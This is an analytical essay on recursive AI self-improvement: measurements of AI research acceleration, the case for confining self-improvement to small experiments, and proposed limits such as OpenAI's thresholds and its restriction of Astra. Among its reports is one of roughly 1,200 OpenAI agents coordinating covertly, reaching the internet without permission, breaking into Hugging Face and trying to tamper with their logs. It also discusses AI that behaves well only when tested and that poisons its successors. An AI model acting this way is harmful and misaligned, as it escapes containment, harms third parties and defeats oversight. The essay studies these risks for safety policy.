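An AI with a 27-hour time horizon fails half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, so it can't necessarily replace a researcher for three working days. A project made up of five such tasks would succeed about 3% of the time if nobody caught or repaired the failures. Failures matter much less when a program can check the result, because the AI can try again. Some research can be checked this way and some can't, but the time horizon is based mainly on tasks that are easier to check. Measuring performance on longer tasks is also becoming difficult, because somebody has to design the tasks and pay skilled people to spend days on each one.

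Anthropic's index has a similar weakness. It combines scores on well-specified tasks, and models are nearing the maximum on many of them. Scores can also rise because developers train models on similar problems. Neither measure directly tests whether an AI can find a promising line of research. Both are still better evidence than lines of code, because they depend on what the models can do rather than how much people use them.

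### Decisions that people still make

At OpenAI, people set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Planning at that level is a minimal share of the work researchers give to agents. Kahn reports that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. METR's understanding was that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training at Anthropic. But researchers there described "signs of life", which METR took to imply that such contributions could come soon (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

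People's share of the work may shrink faster for some kinds of decisions than for others. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the training code of a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on how slow the original code is, so these results don't mean that Anthropic can train its large models 52 times as fast. They do show that AI can far outperform people when someone else has chosen the goal and a computer can check the result.

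Anthropic also tested smaller choices of direction. It took 129 moments when a researcher had sent an investigation off course, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion was judged better in 51% of cases, and that of Mythos Preview, about five months later, in 64%. The test favoured Claude because it included only poor choices by researchers. In 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Such a model would be useful for second opinions, but letting it make every choice would replace many good decisions with worse ones.

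People can also remain formally in charge while their influence shrinks. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much code, and it now has Claude review every proposed change before it is merged. If human reviewers rely on Claude's checks when approving Claude's code, they may still make the final decision but not know enough about a change to reject it.

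### What would show a closed loop

Anthropic uses "closed loop" to mean an AI system that designs and develops its successor by itself. No company has reported one. But a loop can become self-sustaining without being fully automated, and companies could look for evidence of that in several ways.

Companies could start by recording which improvements AI discovered and how much each one contributed to the next model, as Google did for Gemini's training time. They could then test whether the new model is better at making such improvements by giving it and its predecessor the same research problem, compute and amount of human help, and comparing how much each improves a training run. Liu and colleagues recommend this test for small systems. It would cost much more with frontier models, but it would show whether AI is getting better at research or just writing more code.

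The overall pace would then have to keep rising. A single doubling could be a one-time gain from useful tools, after which progress continues at the new speed. If METR repeated its assessment a year later and again found a pace about twice that of 2024 and 2025, that would point to a one-time gain. A pace four times that of 2024 and 2025, without faster growth in staff or compute, would be strong evidence of a self-reinforcing loop. Cotra calculates that extending a compounding acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year, but she calls this extrapolation naive, and one measured change of pace cannot establish that the acceleration compounds.

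The same caution applies to projecting forward the rise in Claude's share of research from less than 1% to 26%. Mowshowitz quotes a forecast by the writer Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's data, that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The forecast could be right, but the last tasks to be automated may be much harder than the first. Better evidence should become available if companies keep their promises. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations ongoing access to its internal data, and OpenAI wants the law to require every AI company to disclose its progress towards RSI.

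## The argument for allowing only small experiments

No single author seems to have made the whole case for confining recursive self-improvement (RSI) to small experiments until people know how to make it safe, so the argument has to draw on several, who agree about much of the danger but propose different responses.

### Who has called for what

The Future of Life Institute has come closest to stating this argument outright. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, its policy director, Mark Brakel (2026), wrote that countries should press companies to limit their use of RSI immediately, until researchers have worked out how to make it safe. He credited this demand to Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, who had published an open letter on AI two weeks earlier, on 14 September. The demand includes a condition for ending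 the limit but doesn't specify how much self-improvement a company could do until then. Allowing only small experiments is one natural way to fill that gap, since researchers can hardly make RSI safe without examples to study.

Türk also argued more broadly for government control. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that he called self-regulation by AI companies "nowhere near sufficient". He wanted the countries that host the leading companies to verify what the companies' models can do, and to require the companies to report serious incidents and examine how their work affects human rights.

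OpenAI itself has said that nobody should develop self-improving AI until it is safe, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka kendini geliştirmeye başlarsa ne olacak?*, a Turkish news report from September. The company reportedly said that such AI could bring great opportunities but that people might lose control of it. OpenAI also plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Presumably it expects to have solved the safety problem by then, or does not count a researcher that people still supervise as full RSI.

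OpenAI's chief scientist was less definite about stopping. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote of a "strong expectation" that AI could keep progressing at its present speed until it reached RSI. He called for "extreme caution" and said that OpenAI would hold back from further scaling "as needed", whatever others did. This leaves the company to decide when to hold back. Pachocki also said that broader interventions were necessary.

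In its June essay, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or temporarily stop if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that RSI could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". His critics quoted this warning in November in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). In the same piece, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's head, said Anthropic should immediately stop pursuing RSI and push for a law requiring its competitors to stop too.

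The September paper by Chan and colleagues was signed by Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and Jeff Clune, who helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine. It calls on governments to develop ways to "pace and constrain scale-ups of automated AI R&D". Governments might, for example, require safety measures before a company goes further, or limit how much AI capabilities may rise in a given period. They might also prepare to halt particular jobs in a data centre. These proposals are looser than a rule that keeps RSI small, because RSI could still grow in steps and with conditions.

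Together, these sources and the people who run small experiments supply most of an argument with six premises:

1. RSI on a large scale could start an intelligence explosion.
2. If the AI's alignment were unreliable when the explosion began, events could outrun people's attempts to correct it.
3. Nobody yet knows how to make full RSI safe.
4. Small experiments carry much less of this risk.
5. Small experiments can yield the knowledge that people need to make RSI safe.
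6. The benefits lost by waiting are worth less than the risk avoided.

The conclusion is that people should do RSI only in small experiments until they know how to make it safe on a larger scale. Chan and colleagues argue that RSI is dangerous, OpenAI and Anthropic concede that the safety problem is unsolved, and Türk and Brakel demand that people wait. The claim that small experiments are safe and useful has the least written support and comes mainly from researchers who run them.

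Someone who accepts that RSI is dangerous but thinks small experiments are unsafe or useless has a reason to ban it altogether, while someone who doubts the danger has no reason to limit it. The argument for small experiments also assumes that a limit would hold, which depends on rivalry and enforcement.

### Whether an explosion is likely enough to matter

The argument requires only that an intelligence explosion be a real possibility, and estimates of the returns to research are close enough to the threshold to support that. Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably getting close to starting an explosion.

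Some researchers suspect the companies of exaggerating. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic called for the option of a pause days after confidentially filing to go public, and not long after investors had valued it at close to $1 trillion. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on the RSI "hype train".

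A product that may soon improve itself appeals to investors, so it makes sense to discount what companies say about RSI. But companies are not the only ones saying it. Geoffrey Hinton, another author of the September paper, has been one of the most outspoken people on AI's dangers since he left Google, as Olson (2026) notes in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*. Critics would also have to show that an explosion is very unlikely, and doubts about a company's motives do not show that.

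### How an explosion could outrun correction

If an intelligence explosion began and the AI systems driving it turned out to have a serious flaw, people would have to notice and repair the flaw before it did irreversible harm.

Evaluators would have much less time than they are used to. Chan and colleagues calculate that if progress became ten times faster, a year's worth of advances at today's pace would take about five weeks. METR's outside assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. If a similar assessment took as long at the faster pace, it would report on models that were behind by about two years of progress at today's pace.

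Some defences would speed up as well. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence in computer security could keep pace with each other, because both happen mostly in software. They are more worried about biology, where AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time.

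People could also lose track of how the systems work. As they do less of the research, they get fewer chances to spot a problem and gradually lose the expertise to fix it. Anthropic's essay contains small signs of this. One employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and realising that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are only anecdotes, and automatic checks can make up for some of the lost understanding. Engineers had missed all of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website, and Anthropic estimated that Claude would have caught about a third of them if it had reviewed every change to the company's code.

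RSI adds a difficulty that most fast-moving technologies do not have, because a flawed AI may pass the flaw on to its successor. Suppose that an important property, such as honesty towards the people in charge, has a 98% chance of passing intact from each AI system to the next. The chance that it survives 20 generations is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

or about 67%. A process that looks very reliable at each step would therefore lose the property about one time in three. This assumes that errors are independent of each other and that nobody ever corrects one.

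In practice, people would probably correct some of these errors. Developers can check every generation against the same written description of the behaviour they want and the same set of tests, rather than only against the previous model. More capable models may also be better at finding flaws. The table shows what happens if developers fix some of the errors in each generation before it builds the next.

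| Share of errors repaired | Chance that the property survives 20 generations |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Half | 82% |
| Nine in ten | 96% |

Errors may not be independent either, which could make matters worse. If the AI that builds a successor and the AI that checks it come from the same family of models, they may share a blind spot, and a flaw that gets past one check will probably get past the rest. An early error could also make later ones more likely, since a slightly dishonest AI is less likely to build an honest one. If the 2% chance of an error grew by a tenth with each generation, the chance of getting through all 20 generations without one would be about 30%.

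Fixed tests are least useful against an AI that behaves well only during tests. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. Developers would then be looking for damage that an AI had tried to hide, which is much harder than finding accidental errors.

Anthropic thinks full RSI could go badly or well. As models build their successors, the rare misbehaviour of today's models might become more common and less well understood with each generation, until people lose control. Or the models might be aligned and capable enough to find safety methods people have missed, or wise enough to stop if they could not find any. Anthropic adds that people may be unable to build the tools that would show which was happening. That would be the most dangerous case, because nobody would know there was anything to correct.

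### What nobody yet knows how to do

Anthropic says that one of its greatest uncertainties is how, if at all, alignment would be solved under full RSI. Others who work on the problem are more pessimistic. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

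The behaviour of existing models is better evidence than opinion. Chan and colleagues describe the Hugging Face incident, in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work on computer security tests in isolation from one another. The agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without permission. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. OpenAI failed to contain these agents even though they were taking a test rather than building a successor.

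The incident was one of many. According to Olson, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Chan and colleagues say that recent models have become harder to oversee, and that the problem of using AI to oversee other AI reliably remains unsolved. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, an online commentary on Pachocki's essay, calls the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's Astra model alarming.

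Most of the cases investigated caused no known harm in the real world. Being unable to show that full RSI is safe is also different from knowing that it is dangerous. Methods that work tolerably well on today's models might keep working as models improve. Doctors do not know that a new drug is safe when they give it to the first volunteer, but they start with a few volunteers and low doses, which is closer to an argument for small experiments than against them.

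A harder problem for the argument is that people might never satisfy its condition. If "safe" means proven safe, the limit would be permanent, because nobody can prove that a large neural network is safe. A weaker, more workable condition might require developers to show, over several rounds of self-improvement, that they can find flaws that other people have planted in the system and repair them before the next round. The system could still have a kind of flaw that nobody had thought to plant, so some risk would remain when the limit ended.

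### Why a small experiment carries less risk

An experiment can be small in several ways, and each removes a different part of the danger. With little compute, the improver can run only a few copies of itself and cannot train a frontier model. A less capable improver is also less likely to break out of its test environment or fool the people checking its work. If people have to approve every change, they can reject any of them. Fewer rounds leave less time for errors to build up. If a property has a 98% chance of surviving each round, it has about a 90% chance of surviving five rounds and a 67% chance of surviving twenty. And if nobody builds the result into a product or uses it to train the next frontier model, its flaws won't reach users or that model.

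Limiting just one of these is not enough. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were only taking part in an evaluation, but there were more than a thousand of them, running on a leading company's own models. A rule that restricted only the number of rounds would still let a very capable model run a short experiment on a computer with a route to the internet. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring developers to run some tests on networks with no outside connection, to stop a system from escaping or copying its weights elsewhere.

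A sealed network contains the AI, but once researchers publish its method of self-improvement, anyone with more compute can try it on a larger scale. "Darwin Gödel Machine" describes its method publicly, even though it says that bigger versions could be unsafe. Researchers could keep the riskiest methods secret, but then fewer people could check their claims about safety.

The premise also assumes that dangerous abilities take a lot of compute, which has been true of language models. But if Steven Byrnes is right that a much better learning algorithm could reach the human level on one gaming graphics card, an experiment could use very little compute and still be dangerous, and the researchers might not find out until it was running. A limit on compute alone would not protect against this.

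### Whether small experiments teach enough

Waiting helps only if people use the time to learn how to make RSI safe. Small experiments let researchers study how self-improvement goes wrong using few resources, but they may miss failures that appear only in more capable systems. For example, researchers can't learn how a strong model would deceive its overseers by testing one too weak to do so.

Some people argue that safety research itself needs strong AI, because researchers need strong models to study and may also need their help. In the spring, Anthropic ran a project to test whether a weak model could reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The score for each method was the share it closed of the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week.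 A group of Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

People chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents did nearly everything else. If strong AI can speed up safety research that much, a limit that kept it out of that research could delay the knowledge people were waiting for. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models at the scale Anthropic uses in its products, which is a reason to doubt that small experiments will show what is safe at a large scale.

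Clune thinks self-improving methods in particular can help. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he points to systems he and his colleagues have built to search automatically for a model's surprising abilities and weaknesses. One of them, Rainbow Teaming, generates a wide variety of prompts meant to make a model misbehave. Developers can then fix the weaknesses it finds, and that step can also be automated.

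These are good reasons to use strong AI in safety research but weaker reasons to let it build its successors. Under a limit on RSI, researchers could still study frontier models, attack them with automatically generated prompts and ask them for ideas. A limit is harder to apply when the research succeeds, because a better alignment method then goes into training the next model. When Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, it was both doing safety research and helping to build a more capable AI. A limit would have to forbid work like this or make an exception for it, and a company could describe much of its ordinary AI research to fit the exception.

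Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, call self-improvement "fraught with danger" in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* and propose making "co-improvement" the goal instead. Developers would train AI to work with human researchers at every stage, from the first idea to the experiments, so that the humans also became better at research. Weston and Foerster expect this to be safer and easier to achieve than AI that improves itself alone.

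Co-improvement directly addresses the loss of human understanding. It is less clear that it addresses speed, because AI would still be helping to build better AI, which is RSI in the broad sense. It would also last only as long as people contributed something, because a company would be tempted to leave them out once they mainly slowed the work down.

### What waiting would cost

Clune gives the possible benefits as his first reason for working on self-improving AI. He believes that superintelligence could relieve most of the suffering caused by diseases such as leukaemia and Alzheimer's and by a lack of clean water or healthy food. It could perhaps even end this suffering, by making every disease curable and creating great abundance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also mentions much longer healthy lives, and enough wealth for everyone to live in ways today's billionaires would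 envy. Even when calling for a slowdown, Amodei acknowledged that people lose something when nobody builds the technology, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic boss Amodei calls for AI slowdown*.

A limit on RSI would postpone only some of these benefits. Scientists could keep using existing AI to look for new medicines, and human researchers could keep improving the AI. Even full RSI would not deliver everything at once. Anthropic notes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. The downside of the limit is therefore that some benefits would arrive somewhat later than they would have with RSI.

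As a rough calculation, suppose that advanced AI would make each year of life worth twice as much, and that the limit would delay this by five years. Each person would lose the equivalent of five ordinary years. Without the delay, someone with 50 years left to live would have the equivalent of 100, and would lose all of them in a catastrophe that killed everybody. For that person, waiting is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about five percentage points.

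| Years of life at stake | Cut in risk needed to justify a five-year delay |
|---|---|
| 10, for someone old or seriously ill | about 25 percentage points |
| 50 | about 5 points |
| 1,000, counting future generations | about 0.25 points |

The answer depends much more on whose lives count than on how much AI would improve life. If AI made life ten times as good instead of twice as good, the figure for someone with 50 years left would rise only from five points to nine.

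Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Future of Life Institute. If he is right and a limit on RSI halved that risk, a five-year delay would be just about worthwhile for someone with 50 years to live, and clearly worthwhile for anyone who gives weight to future generations. If the risk were only 1%, then on the same assumptions the interests of people now alive would not justify the delay.

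The calculation leaves out the possibility that AI could greatly lengthen people's lives, in which case those who died before it did so would lose far more by waiting. On the other side, it also leaves out disasters short of extinction that RSI could cause. Chan and colleagues fear, for instance, that a government or company that got far ahead through an intelligence explosion could escape the checks that now restrain it, such as courts or rival states. Delay is also the easier mistake to undo, because people could lift an unnecessary limit and still get most of the benefits later, although that would not help the families in Clune's essay.

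Türk raised a different issue, arguing that a company should not choose on its own the dangers that everyone else has to live with, according to Global Issues. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in September and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", Hürriyet Daily News reported. Even if the gamble were a good one on average, nearly everyone exposed to it would have had no say. The same complaint applies to a limit on experiments, since patients who might have lived without it would not have agreed to wait. But a government that sets a limit, unlike a company deciding in private, has to answer to at least some of the people it affects.

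Clune's other main reason is that he thinks people will inevitably build self-improving AI, so those who care about safety should be among the builders. That may be a sensible way for a scientist to choose a job, but it is much less useful to a government deciding whether to set a limit, because whether RSI is inevitable depends partly on what governments do. Clune discloses that he has co-founded a company to build such systems, but he also signed the paper that asks governments to find ways of constraining them, so he seems to think building them is compatible with limiting them.

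### What AI researchers think

Private interviews can reach people who have not spoken out publicly. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on 25 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, held in August and September 2025. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, and the remaining five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

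Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They generally agreed that AI could come to improve itself, but disagreed about when this would happen and what to do about it. The academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than the researchers at frontier companies. The company researchers may know more about what the newest models can do, but they also hear about RSI constantly at work and stand to profit from it, so it is hard to say which group is more likely to be right.

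In the Future of Life Institute's November statement, Aguirre says that most experts believe people would lose control of AI systems that improved themselves autonomously. The interviews do not show this, because calling something a severe risk is different from expecting it to happen, and the sample was small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part. They found ten of the 25 through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. People who already worried about the subject were probably more likely to be invited and to accept. The interviews also took place before the incidents and company figures behind most of the 2026 statements, so opinions may have shifted since.

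Seventeen of the 25 researchers interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Twelve said that releasing such a system would help the company's competitors. Ten mentioned that compute is scarce, so a company might gain more by using it for its own research than by selling access to customers. But ten also pointed to financial pressure to release these systems, because companies need revenue and have to impress investors. One professor expected that once AI could carry out whole cycles of research, people would become the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them "by all means".

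The researchers were split over red lines, which Field and colleagues defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if anyone crosses them. A declaration known as the IDAIS Beijing Consensus already includes a red line for RSI: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". This rule requires approval whatever a project's size, so it would forbid even a tiny unapproved project but allow a very large approved one. Some researchers explained why particular measures might be worse than the problem they were meant to solve. Almost all the researchers favoured measures to make companies more open about their work. Openness would not keep RSI small, but without it nobody outside a company could tell how large its experiments had become.

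## Where a limit would be drawn and whether it could be kept

A company willing to keep recursive self-improvement (RSI) small would still need a rule for deciding which of its projects count as small. The rule would need separate limits on compute, the capability of the AI making the improvements, its autonomy, the number of rounds of improvement, and how the result is used.

### Five lines and four hard cases

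One version of such a rule, with numbers chosen only for illustration, would allow an experiment if:

- it uses less than a thousandth of the compute of the largest training run so far;
- the improver is no more capable than models that anyone could buy a year earlier;
- a person approves every lasting change;
- it stops after five rounds;
- nothing it produces goes into a product or a frontier model without a separate review.

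This rule would forbid some of the best-known small experiments. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds and installed its changes without human approval. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers ran on a much newer model than the rule allows. A more sensible rule would let the limits trade off against each other, so that a weak model on a sealed network could run for hundreds of rounds while a frontier model would need permission for each one.

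Other cases are harder because they fall within some limits and outside others.

| Case | Compute | Improver's capability | Autonomy | Rounds | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier model improves only its own tools | Within | Over | Depends on who approves the edits | Usually within | Over, once staff use the tools for research |
| A thousand small experiments at once | Each within, but together as much as the largest run | Within, if the models are weak | Over in practice, if nobody can review them all | Each within | Depends on who combines the findings |
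| A method found on a small model goes into a frontier training run | Within, until the frontier run | Within | Within | Within | Over |
| Everyday use of coding agents | Over in total | Over | Within on paper | No clear way to count | Over |

A frontier model can rewrite its own scaffold with so little compute that no plausible compute limit would apply. The gains can still be large. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best scaffold roughly tripled a newer model's score on one benchmark. For this kind of self-improvement, limits on capability and use matter much more than limits on compute.

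A thousand small experiments could add up to a large gain. Andrej Karpathy's two-day run found changes that together cut a small model's training time by about 11%. If ten such sets of changes were independent and all worked at frontier scale, a developer who combined them could train a model in about a third of the time. Real findings would overlap, so the gain would be smaller, but no single experiment would have looked dangerous. The limits therefore have to apply to a company's total as well as to each project. The count of rounds also has to carry over between experiments, because a team could otherwise stop after five rounds and use the result to start a "new" experiment.

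When a method moves from a small model to a frontier one, only the last limit applies, and it is the hardest to enforce. A company can keep weights and code on a sealed machine, but anyone who reads the results can remember the idea and use it elsewhere. Some findings also have to be shared, because the experiments are allowed in order to learn how to make RSI safe. A rule could let researchers share evidence of failures freely and require a review before a new training method is used in a frontier run. The reviewers could ask how much compute the method would save, but they would find it harder to judge a method that made a model both more honest and more useful.

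Everyday coding agents are the largest case by far. A limit that exempted them would miss most of the self-improvement that companies already do, but including them would mean rolling back ordinary work. Requiring human approval of each change would not resolve this. At ten minutes each, reviewing 100,000 changes would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight people working for a year. A company could afford to hire them, but it would lose much of the speed that made the agents attractive, so reviewers would face constant pressure to approve changes without reading them.

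A fixed compute limit would also become less strict over time. If algorithms kept becoming about three times as efficient every year, after three years researchers could do with the permitted compute what would have taken about 27 times as much at the start. Regulators would have to cut the limit by about two thirds every year to keep it equally strict.

### What the existing proposals would forbid

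The main proposals draw the line in very different places. Ban RSI, a protest campaign that rallied outside Anthropic's offices in November 2026, wants to stop companies from using ever stronger models for AI research. The Economic Observer, a Chinese newspaper, proposed a five-level scheme in July, in an article that Huxiu reprinted as *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI Starts Building Itself", 2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to halting development at a certain point. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested limiting whichever company is ahead, in a thread that Willison (2026) quoted. The oldest proposal is the red line in the IDAIS Beijing Consensus, which Chinese and Western scientists agreed to in 2024.

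| Proposal | What it forbids | What it permits | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban RSI | Large companies using models stronger than today's for AI research | Research with today's models; safety research with stronger ones | Testers try to get around safeguards that block AI research |
| Economic Observer | Unsupervised development of full RSI | Everything else, with stricter conditions as AI does more | Permanent logs, audits and outside access to models |
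| OpenAI | Further development at the "Critical" threshold, until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Work below the threshold | OpenAI's own tests and judgement |
| IDAIS Beijing | AI improving itself without human approval | Approved projects of any size | Registration of large models and training runs |
| Howard | The leading company using its best model for frontier research | Everyone else using that model | Rankings show who leads, but not how the leader uses its model |

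Ban RSI's rule limits only how capable the model doing the improving can be, so a company could run a million copies of today's models for as many rounds as it liked. The campaign expects progress to continue at its present pace, but more chips and better scaffolds could still speed up research. The campaign would measure a model's capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index together with cost, which would partly address models that are no more capable but much cheaper to run.

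To enforce the rule, the campaign wants stronger models to carry safeguards that block AI research, as some already do for hacking. Anthropic tried something similar in June when, according to Willison, it secretly made Claude Fable 5 less effective at certain requests, such as building the infrastructure for training frontier models. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and withdrew the policy after an outcry from researchers. Such a block can therefore be built, but it would be much harder to use inside an AI company, where much of the programming relates to AI research. Testing the safeguards would also not show whether the company had kept a copy of the model without them.

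Under Howard's rule, the company with the best model could not use it for frontier research, but everyone else could. The frontier could still advance, because the company in second place could use the leader's model to build a better one, and the two would then swap roles. Howard was therefore wrong to argue that the frontier would "by definition" stop advancing. His rule would do more to stop one company from pulling far ahead, which was his other aim. Howard did not want to slow RSI down himself, but was pointing out what a company that did want this, and had the best model, ought to do.

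The Economic Observer's scheme comes closest to a rule about size, although it sorts projects by how much of the work AI does:

1. Ordinary research assistance needs no extra limits.
2. A system that automatically optimises towards a fixed goal must run in isolation and keep logs.
3. A system that forms its own hypotheses and changes its own structure has limited access to resources and must pass outside tests.
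4. A system that does most of the research needs a special licence and continuous audits.
5. Full RSI may not proceed unsupervised, and every experiment needs the strictest safeguards and a joint international evaluation.

The newspaper criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for regulating the model's abilities but not the loop itself. It proposes breaking the loop with four "gates" that would control what the AI may change, what resources it can use, who evaluates the results, and deployment. The evaluation gate would prevent the same system from proposing a change, testing it and judging the test. This is a good idea, but two copies of one model would hardly count as separate systems, because they share blind spots. The newspaper also wants developers to carry liability insurance matched to their level, which would require insurers to price disasters that have never happened.

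Companies would have an obvious reason to describe their work as level 1. A coding agent counts as ordinary assistance when one engineer uses it, but a thousand engineers who each direct several agents may together be running something closer to level 4. Krystal Jackson, who leads a project on RSI at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, examines how to distinguish routine AI development from true RSI in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, and asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Assessing the whole configuration is better than assessing the model alone, since the same model can be harmless as an assistant and risky in an automated loop. When the institute announced the project, it said there were no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring.

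### OpenAI's threshold

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold when, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. At that threshold, the framework requires only tighter security. The research intern that OpenAI announced in September sounds close to that threshold.

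A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". It also reaches the threshold if it produces a generational improvement, like the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level.

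An online forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that OpenAI's limit would apply too late. If "several months" means six, a company would make as much progress as two and a half years at the 2024 pace would bring before it met the second condition (the post rounds this up to about three). Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace, and METR's assessment suggests that Anthropic has roughly reached it. A company at that pace would still be far from having to stop under OpenAI's rule.

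The post also objects that nobody has defined a generational improvement precisely enough to measure one, and that OpenAI judges for itself whether it has crossed the line. Outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cybersecurity risks, but none tested it for self-improvement. The post proposes that an independent body call a halt when METR's time horizon reaches two months, about the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. It estimated that this would take roughly two years. METR's November figures, a horizon of 27 hours doubling every 3.6 months, imply a little over one year. This line is clearer than OpenAI's, but the horizon gets harder to measure as tasks get longer.

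Another clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if it can confirm that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The post calls this an escape hatch. To use it, OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the competitor. OpenAI decides whether it has met these conditions, so the strength of the clause depends on the company's judgement under competitive pressure.

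### What happened when OpenAI restricted Astra

The framework faced its first serious test in the summer of 2026, over cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI safety experts thought the models behind the Hugging Face break-in might already have passed the Critical threshold for hacking, which also requires a halt.

OpenAI did slow down. On 20 July it shut down the service that ran code during training, then restored it with restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August it found preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might be Critical, and moved all work on it to more secure systems. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still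 on hold while it did smaller runs to check the model's behaviour. This is the closest a leading company has come to a rule of small experiments first. These measures were also expensive, since monitoring alone added about 20% to the cost of running the models it covered.

The halt was short. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards for release. By 6 September, Willison's blog described it as released. This is consistent with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards. But OpenAI was still working out what those safeguards should be when the model was nearly ready. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

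The restriction also produced rare data on where research goes when a company limits part of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after 7 August. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the other models had previously been using about three times as much computing as Astra-class models, and that the total allocation fell by only about 2%.

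OpenAI thinks researchers moved some of their experiments to unrestricted models, and staff told the company the same. The evidence covers a single week at one company, and nobody knows how useful the replacement work was. The restriction was meant to contain Astra, not to slow research, so the evidence does not show that it failed. But the evidence suggests that a limit on the strongest model would leave most of a company's research running. If the researchers found a better training method using a weaker model, they could apply it to Astra as soon as the restriction ended.

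A rule meant to slow RSI would therefore have to cover what companies do with the compute it frees. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, see this as an opportunity. They would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and give companies incentives to move staff and compute into safety work and into applying AI in other fields, such as science. Without such incentives, a company would probably choose whatever helped its next model most. OpenAI has also said that debates about pacing should consider how best to use restricted compute.

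### What outsiders could check

Chips are fairly easy to track. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, and thousands of them in one place need a large building and a lot of electricity. An inspector can also count them. An algorithm is harder to track because a person can email it or remember it.

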